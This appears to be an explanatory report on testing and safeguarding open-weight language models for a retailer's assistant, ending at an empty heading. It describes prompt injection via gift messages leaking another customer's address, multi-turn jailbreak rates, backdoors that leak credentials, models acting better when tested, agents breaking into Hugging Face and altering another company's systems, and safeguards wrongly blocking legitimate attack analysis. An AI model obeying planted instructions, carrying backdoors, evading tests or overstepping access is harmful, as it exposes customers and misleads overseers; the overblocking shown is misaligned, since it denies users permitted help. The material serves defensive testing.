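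Cloudflare describes its Inkling service as intended for low-traffic testing and internal use. This limit seems to concern the service's capacity, even though it looks like a research disclaimer. Cloudflare contrasts these uses with high-volume production and lists missing technical features. The retailer shouldn't infer from the limit that the model would be safe on a service with more capacity.

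The simplest protection is to find the original developer's model card, save a dated copy, and check it again before launch and after each update. The retailer using VibeVoice would have found the notice of misuse this way.

### Whether deployers read disclaimers

No published study appears to have measured whether deployers read or follow research-only disclaimers. Microsoft's notice shows that some people used VibeVoice against its stated intent, but not whether they were deploying a product or had seen the disclaimer, which someone planning fraud would have ignored.

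Everything else is inferred from downloads, licences and hosting. The 35,100 downloads of the smaller VibeVoice model suggest continuing interest, but they could come from researchers, companies or automated systems. Permissive licences allow commercial use but don't show how common it is. On Hugging Face, users of the model opened discussions titled "Where is vibevoice large ?????" and "Can I use this for voice cloning?", and none of the listed titles is about the research-only limit. This is weak evidence, because people usually post when something stops working, and a title doesn't show what they read beforehand.

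Invideo, which sells AI video tools, is the clearest case of a company that read a disclaimer. In a guide, it explains that Microsoft labels VibeVoice as research-only and that "most commercial teams should treat that as a no". In the same guide, it invites readers to run the larger VibeVoice model in its own product, alongside commercial speech services. Microsoft's advice doesn't rule out commercial use after further testing and development. Invideo may have done that work, but the guide doesn't mention any.

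## Testing the model and adding safeguards before and after launch

Developers that tell firms to test a model before using it seldom explain how to do it or when to stop. The retailer can divide the work into seven steps:

1. Confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the developer published.
2. List the harms the assistant could cause in this particular job.
3. Attack the model on its own.
4. Add safeguards.
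5. Attack the whole system, including its instructions, filters and connections to other software.
6. Repeat the relevant tests after every change.
7. Monitor the assistant while customers use it.

Several of these steps appear in joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA released in October 2026. Microsoft says the paper is meant to help enterprises manage the risks of open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises its advice. The two companies plan to cover the systems and applications around a model in later papers, so the evidence for step 5 must come mostly from other sources.

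### Checking the file

Tests of a model's behaviour can't establish where the model came from. Someone may have altered the copy the retailer found, and the altered copy may pass every test the original would pass. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise firms to "establish provenance before behavior". A developer can sign its file with a private cryptographic key, and the retailer can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the file since. If there is no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the file's integrity as an open risk.

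The retailer can also compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash on the developer's page. This would reveal a corrupted or substituted download, but not an attack by someone who had also taken over the developer's page.

A model's file format can also create a security risk. Researchers at the security company F5 warned that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone loads an untrusted file, and that a hosting platform's scans don't guarantee safety. The retailer can avoid this risk by choosing a format that stores only the weights, such as safetensors.

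### Listing the harms

Microsoft and NVIDIA sort a model's risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types. The retailer can start from their list and cross out whatever doesn't apply to customer service. For each remaining harm, it needs a definition of failure that two employees would apply in the same way, and a limit on how often it will accept that failure. The entries below are hypothetical.

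| Harm | What counts as a failure | How often the retailer could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals another customer's address | The log shows a request for a record that isn't the customer's own | At most once a year |
| It issues a refund that the customer isn't owed | The refund breaks the written policy | A few small ones a month |
| It misstates the returns deadline | The date differs from the one on the website | Occasionally, if staff honour the wrong date |
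| It says something offensive | Two employees agree that it was offensive | A few times a month |

The retailer should set these limits before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the model happens to achieve.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

The retailer first attacks the model without filters to see what would happen if a filter failed or an attacker got around it. If it makes 300 attempts to get the model to obey a planted instruction and all of them fail, the 3/n rule for perfect scores in a model card puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 1%. The rule works because 300 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when the success rate p is 1%.

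A 1% attack success rate can still lead to regular failures. If ten attackers a month each try five times, the chance that at least one of the 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Over a year, with 600 attempts, the chance is more than 99%.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true. The retailer's 300 test messages may be ten messages, each worded 30 ways. If the model treats all the wordings of a message alike, the retailer has run only ten trials, and a clean result in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. The retailer would learn more from 30 different kinds of message than from another 300 rewordings.

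Real attacks aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan on attempts to plant instructions in what the model reads. A single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some situations were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so many of the later attempts were made where almost nothing would have worked.

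The formula can therefore overstate the danger from someone who keeps trying similar attacks, but it can badly understate the danger from a skilled attacker. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests in which the nonprofit FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Of 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts guided the search, 77% of 500 attacks were universal against Grok and 46.2% of 500 against Gemini.

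These tests concerned weapons and hacking, not customer service, but a retailer whose own staff improvise the attacks should still assume that an experienced attacker would do considerably better than they do.

Attackers can also reuse an attack on more than one model. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of successful attacks on one model also worked on others. If an attacker first practises on a private copy of an open-weight model, the retailer's logs might show only the final, successful attempt.

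### Errors by the judge

If another language model judges whether each attack succeeded, the measured rate depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the model being tested:

measured rate = p × (share of real successes the judge catches) + (1 − p) × (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags)

A judge that catches 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers makes a robust model look worse than it is and a weak model look better. If the true attack success rate is 1%, the retailer will measure 2.8%, and about seven in ten of the flagged answers will be harmless. If the true rate is 90%, the retailer will measure only 72%.

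An employee can correct much of this by checking the judge's work. In 300 attempts with a true success rate of 1%, the judge would flag about eight answers, which take a few minutes to read. The employee should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, since it would miss one successful attempt in five. For leaks and refunds, the retailer can avoid the problem by counting what the assistant did in the order system.

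When a test has to assess the content of an answer, it helps to give the judge more precise instructions. Scale AI's *Fortress* uses a separate marking guide for each prompt and a panel of model judges, and describes this approach as more reliable than one general guide or a keyword search.

### Single messages and whole conversations

Many published tests send the model one message at a time, but the retailer's customers will hold conversations with it. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared single-message and conversational attacks on eight open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, then had another language model pursue forbidden goals in conversations of about five to ten turns, adapting to the answers.

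| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average success rate rose from about 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but by their figures it ranges from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

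The ranking of the models also changed. A retailer that compared only single-message results would have preferred Qwen to Gemma, although attacks succeeded in 86% of conversations with Qwen and 26% with Gemma. The researchers credit Google's attention to alignment for Gemma's result. Gemma, by far the smallest of the eight models, may also have sometimes failed to produce harmful content because it wasn't capable enough.

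The exact rates are uncertain because it is unclear how many conversations each model had. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 forbidden goals with five strategies each would make 480 conversations per model. If 499 is the total, each model had about 62 conversations, and a rate of 54% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If 499 is the number per model, the margin is about four points.

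They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model even then, to run the attacks and judge the results. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, and errors in judging could have raised or lowered the rates.

Cisco sells AI security products, and its researchers used one of them for the tests. They drew the single-message prompts from a private collection and wrote that the findings should inform readers about the value of professional security products. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, gpt-oss-20b refused 96–98% of the time, which is roughly in line with Cisco's single-message result. Those tests don't confirm the much higher jailbreak rate that Cisco reported in conversations.

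Cisco returned to the question in May 2026, this time with closed models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) again found that the models ranked differently when tested with single messages than when tested with conversations. Cisco has the same commercial interest as before, but the retailer can act on the finding without trusting Cisco's numbers by including conversations in its own tests.

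Several of these developers have since released newer models, so the 2025 rates are mainly of historical interest. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, measures how often planted instructions compromise an agent within 15 attacks, which is closer to the retailer's main worry than Cisco's forbidden goals. The rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

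Gray Swan is also a security company, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with NVIDIA. But NVIDIA's model did worst on planted instructions, so there is little sign that the partnership skewed the results in NVIDIA's favor.

The cloud company Ubicloud was more favourable about open models, finding that they matched leading closed ones on standard published safety tests. The two findings are compatible. Zou argues that fixed tests give false comfort because their attacks don't adapt to the model. Public test scores are therefore useful for deciding which models to keep on the shortlist and which to drop.

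### Adding safeguards

The retailer's most reliable safeguard is probably to limit what the assistant can access and do, because such limits, unlike a filter, don't depend on recognising an attack. If customers have to log in, ordinary software can pass the assistant only that customer's records, so a customer who takes control of the assistant could see only their own orders. The payment system can also reject any refund above the price of the order, whatever the assistant requests. Chang and colleagues advise firms to limit what a model connects to, and not to let its output automatically trigger services that could affect security.

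Filters are for harms that such rules can't prevent. A filter may check customers' messages, the assistant's answers, or both. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, recommends adding one to Inkling. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against the model alone, and a filter stops 90% of those, independently of what made them succeed. Only 0.1% of attacks then succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attacks falls from 39% to about 5%. Over 600 attacks, the chance is still about 45% with the filter.

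This calculation again relies on a weak assumption, that the model and the filter fail independently. A message odd enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, particularly if both learned from similar examples. If the filter stops 90% of ordinary attacks but only half of those that beat the model, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 22%, more than four times the earlier estimate.

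A filter's advertised detection rate usually comes from a broad collection of attacks, many of which the model would have refused anyway. The retailer should instead test the filter on the attacks that got past the model, and record the results separately. For example:

| Stage | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Sent to the model | 600 |
| Refused by the model | 570 |
| Stopped by the filter, out of the 30 that beat the model | 21 |
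| Successful against both | 9 |

This filter stops 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even if it is advertised as stopping 95%. Recording the stages separately also shows how much the retailer depends on the filter. If the filter stopped working, 30 of the 600 attacks would succeed instead of nine.

Published results for hosted models show that persistent attackers can often get past safeguards. VentureBeat cites the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which reports attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, a reduction of just over a quarter. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report, describes tests in which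 layered protections failed when attackers targeted each filter in turn.

Limiting attempts can help where filters share the model's blind spots. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the retailer blocks accounts after repeated suspicious messages, and this cuts monthly attempts from 50 to ten, the chance of at least one success in a month falls from about 39% to about 10%. Determined attackers can open new accounts, so the retailer would have to make that slow or expensive.

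### The cost of false alarms

Any safeguard that detects attacks will sometimes mistake a customer for an attacker. The retailer has 10,000 conversations a month, about ten of which contain an attack. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless conversations will interrupt about 100 customers a month. If the ten attackers make 50 attempts that succeed 1% of the time, the filter prevents about 0.45 successes a month, so it interrupts more than 200 customers for every successful attack it prevents.

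Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, as in the choice between models A and B, and on whether interrupted customers reach an employee or lose the conversation. The retailer could use a strict filter for messages that lead to refunds and a lenient one for questions about opening hours.

Safeguards that wrongly block a request can do serious harm when the user urgently needs an answer. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attempted exploit and blocked it.

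The retailer should therefore test its filter on several hundred real customer messages, with personal details removed, as well as on attacks. These should include angry complaints and messages that mention stolen parcels or quote an earlier email, because a filter may mistake them for attacks. Even if the filter raised no false alarms in 300 such messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which would interrupt 100 customers a month.

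### Testing the whole system

A model's robustness can vary greatly with the system around it, so testing in one setting can miss weaknesses in another. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. On a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The retailer should therefore build a copy of its assistant with the real instructions, filters and tools but invented customers and orders. It should test attacks through every source of text the model reads. Besides customers' messages, these may include delivery notes, product reviews, attached documents and old emails, any of which an outsider could have written. The tests should include whole conversations and repeated attempts by the same person.

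The retailer should also report the number of attempts behind each success rate, because a rate for a single attempt can't be compared with a rate within 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about planted instructions and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts.

Outside testers would be worth paying for at this stage if the assistant can do real damage. Employees who built the system share its designers' assumptions, and a public competition showed that outsiders can find many weaknesses. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) worked, The Decoder reports. All 22 models in the competition failed at least once. A small retailer can't afford testing on this scale, but a few days with one experienced tester would still be a better use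 of its money than thousands more automated messages of the same kind.

### When the developer's results stop applying

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. This is dangerous because the retailer will naturally check whether the modified model still answers customers well, and a model with weakened protections can pass that check.

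Fine-tuning on old support tickets rewards the model for answering as the retailer's staff did. Few of the tickets will contain an attack, so almost nothing in the training rewards a refusal. The training can change the weights that produce refusals without lowering any score the retailer tracks. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The International AI Safety Report describes a model that, after being trained to give insecure coding advice, gave unsafe instructions in other areas.

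Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware but shifts its outputs slightly. This shift probably won't change an answer to which the model assigns a high probability, such as a delivery date stated in its prompt. It can more easily change a close decision between refusing and complying. If most refusals of clever attacks are close decisions, compression will affect them before it affects ordinary answers.

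To detect such a change, the retailer should send the same attacks to the original and the modified model. Suppose six of 300 attacks work on the original and 18 work on the compressed copy. Four work on both, so two work only on the original and 14 only on the copy. If compression had made no difference, the 16 attacks with different outcomes should have split about evenly. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to two only about once in 240 comparisons, so the retailer can be fairly sure that compression made the model more vulnerable to these attacks. Using different attacks on each version would have given a much less precise answer.

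The retailer decides when its downloaded weights change, but Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that compression, prompts, generation settings and the software that runs the model can still affect the results. How much testing the retailer has to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A different model, or a new fine-tuned version | Every step, starting with the file |
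| Compression, or new software to run the model | The paired attacks and a sample of ordinary requests |
| New instructions or generation settings | The attacks on the whole system |
| A new tool or source of data | The list of harms, then the attacks on the whole system |
| A new version of the filter | The attacks that beat the model, and the harmless messages |
| An update to a hosted model | The attacks on the whole system, ideally before switching |

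The retailer should reserve some test attacks that engineers don't use in everyday development. If engineers keep adjusting the instructions until all 300 test messages fail, the instructions will be tailored to those messages, and the result will no longer predict much about how well the system resists other attacks.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, real attackers will try things that the testers didn't. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Developers may take a long time to retrain a model and distribute new weights, so the two companies also advise firms to keep controls they can update quickly, such as filters, access restrictions and human oversight. They also recommend responding promptly to vulnerability reports, because attackers may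 read them too.

Reading random conversations is a poor way to find rare attacks. If five of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations contain a successful attack and an employee reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing any of them is about 10%. Automatic alerts work much better for harms that leave a trace, such as a request for another customer's record or several refunds to one account. Random reading is still useful for finding common problems that no alert covers, such as a wrong returns deadline.

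For alerts to be useful, the retailer needs a named person who can respond by switching off refunds or the whole assistant, including at weekends. Customers need a way to reach an employee while either is off. The retailer should also keep the previous working version, since undoing the last change is often the quickest fix. The logs will contain customers' personal information, which is another reason to limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

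### What a small deployer can skip

A small firm can skip testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, since anyone who wants the model for that can download it. The firm can also skip trying to retrain the model to be harmful. It can skip offensive cyber tests like SaferAI's too, unless the assistant can run code.

The retailer doesn't have to write every test. In December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for measuring and reducing the risks that it and Microsoft had defined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The company Artificial Analysis uses the same definitions in a public safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The tools and index can replace much of step 3 if the retailer runs the published weights unchanged, but they can't replace step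 5 because nobody else has the retailer's instructions, tools and order records.

A retailer whose assistant only answers questions from a public help page can skip even more. The assistant has no private information to steal and can't issue refunds, so checking the file, spending an afternoon attacking the assistant and asking it a set of ordinary questions would probably be enough. Testing should increase with what the assistant can do, and disconnecting a tool often takes less work than testing it.

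### What the retailer can't test

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the model receives a specific trigger. Even a very large test is unlikely to include the trigger by accident. A trigger of three words in a set order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of a trillion combinations. After 300 or even three million clean trials, the retailer would still know almost nothing about whether the model has such a backdoor. The 1% limit from 300 clean attempts applies only to inputs like those the retailer tried.

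Planting a backdoor can be cheap. Help Net Security's article on the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft's researchers turned a capable model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, but also found that advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits.

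Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It relies partly on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the data used to poison them, which lets it extract suspicious phrases and rank them as possible triggers. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, so the search is easier than my trillion possibilities suggest. But a clean scan is only mildly reassuring. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that Microsoft doesn't present it as a cure for every backdoor.

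A valid signature would rule out tampering after the developer signed the file, but not poisoned training data or a backdoor that the developer put there. The retailer's best protection is again to limit the model's access, because the model can't leak a password it never receives.

Rare misaligned behaviour poses a similar problem. If the assistant did something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000, without anyone attacking it, the retailer would expect about one such case a year. To have a 95% chance of producing one before launch, the retailer would need to run about 300,000 realistic conversations, and someone would still have to notice the bad one. The model might also behave better when it detects a test. Only the developer and specialist evaluators have much chance of finding such behaviour in advance, by examining the model's reasoning or constructing situations that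 make the behaviour more likely.

### When not to deploy

The retailer has decided to accept at most one leaked address a year. With 600 attempts a year, the success rate has to be below about 0.17%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 independent attempts without a leak. The retailer's 300 attempts without a leak can't rule out a rate as high as 1%, or six leaks a year. Writing 1,800 attacks that really differ from one another would be difficult for a small firm.

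If the order system can restrict each customer to their own records, the retailer doesn't need that proof and can launch once it has checked that the restriction works. If an old order system can only give the assistant access to all records or none, the retailer should give it none. The assistant can still explain the returns policy and pass questions about particular orders to employees. This is usually better than abandoning the project, and the retailer can add access later when it has a system that can restrict it.

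The retailer shouldn't deploy even a smaller version of the assistant if the job requires sensitive data and the retailer can't establish where the file came from, or if nobody will be available to respond to alerts. It should also stop if the system keeps exceeding its limits after repairs, even if a competitor has launched something similar.

A charity that wants to use the same model on a crisis helpline would find it harder to make safe. One dangerous answer could contribute to a death, access restrictions would not prevent it, and a filter might block a caller who needs to talk about suicide. The charity would need evidence about very rare failures, but it has no means of collecting that evidence. It should keep people answering the phone unless trained staff supervise the model's conversations and a specialist organisation has tested the model for them.

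## Who should be responsible for adversarial robustness

The retailer can do much of this testing itself, but it could fairly object to doing so, since the developer trained the model and decided how little to test. The developer could answer that it never connected the model to anyone's order records. This disagreement rests on four principles for allocating responsibility, which don't always assign it to the same party.

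### Four principles applied to one leak

Imagine the retailer skipped most of the testing and launched an assistant built on a free open-weight model. When the assistant looks up an order, it also reads any gift message the customer added. A fraudster writes a gift message that tells the assistant to include another customer's address in its reply, and it does. The developer had tested whether the model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it obeys commands hidden in other text. The retailer had tested only whether the assistant answered ordinary questions correctly.

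One principle is that responsibility follows control. On this view, a party should answer only for what it could have changed, and since each party could have changed something different, each should answer for its own decisions. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, defends this view in *Responsibility follows control*. He holds developers responsible for training and release, firms that build products responsible for permissions and deployment, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. Drupal works similarly. The project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website built with its code, but when someone reports a security flaw, its security team keeps the flaw private while preparing a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade.

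By this principle, the retailer is responsible for giving the assistant access to every customer's records, and the developer for releasing a model that obeys planted commands. Only the retailer could have stopped the leak on the day it happened. But if only control at that time counted, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing its model's weights, so it makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for the choices it made while it still had control.

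A different principle puts responsibility on whoever knows about a weakness or could most easily find out. The premises are that only a party that knows about a danger can act on it, and that ignorance is a poor excuse when finding out would have been easy. The second premise is essential here because neither party knew of the weakness. If responsibility required actual knowledge, both would be excused and would have a reason not to test.

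The developer could have discovered the general weakness with an existing benchmark, but only the retailer could easily have known that strangers' gift messages reached the model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that often no party knows enough about both a system's production and its use to assess the risks reliably. The knowledge principle therefore also requires the parties to share what they know. For example, the developer could have written "we did not test resistance to planted instructions" in the model card with almost no effort.

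The third principle is that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks, because otherwise they can keep the gains and leave other people with the losses. Cobbe and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed in the 1990s that software vendors demanded property rights over their products while denying responsibility for what the products did. In the gift-message case, the retailer profits most directly, by spending less on customer service. The developer gave the model away, though it may gain reputation or paying customers for other services. A chip maker may profit too, but nobody would expect it to test the retailer's assistant, so profit is a better guide to who should pay for safety work than to who should do it.

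The last principle gives responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It assumes that the purpose of assigning responsibility is to prevent harm, and that money spent on an expensive precaution could have prevented more harm elsewhere. Suppose the developer could train the model to resist planted commands for $500,000, and each firm could restrict its assistant to one customer's records for $2,000. If 100 firms use the model, they can all add the restriction for $200,000, so they are responsible. Above 250 firms, the restrictions would cost more than the training, so the developer is responsible. But the developer of a downloadable model doesn't know how many firms have deployed it.

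These invented figures also assume that both precautions work equally well, but in this case only the access restriction was certain to stop the leak. This strengthens the case against the retailer, although the developer could still have protected firms that can't restrict access so easily.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* combines several of these principles for firms in regulated work. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the firm that uses the system primarily responsible. In the gift-message case, the retailer would probably bear primary responsibility and the developer would still bear some.

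### Why each party expects another to act

Interviews with engineers suggest that companies won't divide the work sensibly unless someone assigns it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

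Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. One participant compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled demonstration translation systems from existing parts thought the client who deployed one was ultimately responsible for it. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company, much closer to the users, was glad that program managers dealt with customers so that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

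This way of working may also help explain why model cards contain little detail. Participants didn't expect customers to see the cards, and one team had a contractor write its first card. A contractor who joined after the important decisions may not know which attacks the team never tested.

But one participant's team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people. Others could still build such a system, but it would take more work. A developer that can't prevent every misuse may still be able to make some misuse harder, so being unable to control what people do is a weak excuse for not trying.

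The interviews predate ChatGPT and were mostly about harms such as bias and military use, not attacks on a model. With only 27 interviewees, they also can't establish how common the attitude is. Still, we should expect failures like the gift-message leak if the developer assumes deployers will test and the retailer assumes the developer already has. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes failures hard to trace and each party can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations as one of nine categories of conditions under which accountability fails.

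In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Gray Widder compares this with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor ran the factories. The comparison counts against both a retailer that blames its model supplier for everything and a developer that leaves the testing to its users.

Widder and Nafus suggest, among other remedies, that customers ask suppliers harder questions and put the answers in contracts. A large buyer could do this, but a small retailer that downloads a free model has little to bargain with. A hosting platform has more influence. Partnership on AI suggests that platforms could check a model's documentation for evidence of appropriate testing, possibly before accepting the upload. It warns that reviewing uploads in advance could make the platform a publisher and slow developers who release frequent revisions.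 A platform could avoid much of this by labelling models that have no adversarial test results instead of blocking them.

### The developer's case

Developers can argue that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Cobbe and colleagues agree that a supplier can't account for all the risks without knowing its customers' many and changing uses. AI researchers disagree about how far a developer's duty extends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites a survey in which about half of language-technology researchers thought professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

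Many weaknesses don't depend on how a model is used. A developer can test whether its model obeys commands hidden in text without knowing that a retailer will use it to read gift messages, because emails, web pages and product reviews can carry the same attack. A developer that can't foresee the retailer's use is excused from testing the retailer's order system, but not from testing for attacks that would work in thousands of products.

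Developers of open-weight models can add that anyone can alter the weights, so a test of the original reveals little about altered copies. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on the first one's answers). His comparison is imperfect because distillation leaves the original model's safeguards intact, and a company can monitor its own fine-tuning service. But he is right that developers shouldn't leave out a safeguard just because someone could remove it. The retailer in this case also ran the model unaltered, so the developer's results would have applied to it directly.

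A developer's loss of control over a model after release is, if anything, a reason to test it more beforehand. Partnership on AI repeats a suggestion that evaluators should hold open models to "a higher bar" than closed ones because fewer precautions are available after release.

Finally, a developer can argue that openness contributes to safety because it lets outsiders find weaknesses the developer missed. This is true of models that attract researchers' attention, but outsiders may not test the others, and most published results for a model still come from only one organisation. When outsiders find a weakness, firms that have already downloaded the model remain exposed until they hear about it and act.

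### The open-weight letter and its critics

A public dispute over the value of outside testing began in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models. Kimi K3's model card contains no safety results. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the US government was debating how to respond to the rapid improvement of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

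The signatories acknowledge that developers can't control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that openness can still improve safety, because many researchers can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. But they don't ask developers to run any particular test before release. They present the freedom to evaluate a model as a benefit to customers, though the retailer also needs somebody to do the evaluation. The signatories request public investment in shared evaluation tools, which would make that work cheaper.

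Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign. In Anthropic's statement, chief executive Dario Amodei denies ever advocating a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing."

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." He gives the example of a capable model that might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence takes years. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. The letter's claim about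 safeguards is more cautious than the one he rejects, since the signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA benefits when models increase demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, worry that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain the positions.

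This dispute is mainly about catastrophic misuse and national security, so resolving it might not help the retailer. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models from testing entirely, but a model too weak to help anyone make a virus can still follow instructions in a gift message and reveal an address. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He excludes ordinary product failures as grounds for blocking a release, though he would still make developers responsible for testing their models.

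MacCarthy's argument for reviewing open-weight models before release is closer to the retailer's problem because it starts from ordinary use. He argues that everyday use of open and closed models creates similar foreseeable risks, and that publishing the weights is a separate business decision. He concludes that any justification for government oversight of closed models also applies to open ones. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a misconfigured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing.

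He would also ban models that fail the review, and enforce the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. Amodei objects to banning American businesses from using open-weight models, arguing that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. That objection is serious for a policy against bioweapons but much weaker for one protecting the retailer's customers, because the firm that endangers them is a legitimate business that downloads its model from an ordinary platform. A ban would still be excessive for a model whose only fault is that it obeys planted commands, since deployers can use it safely where it has no access to private data. Deployers need to know about the fault, and a review would help them only if it tested for hijacking and published the result.

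### The deployer's case

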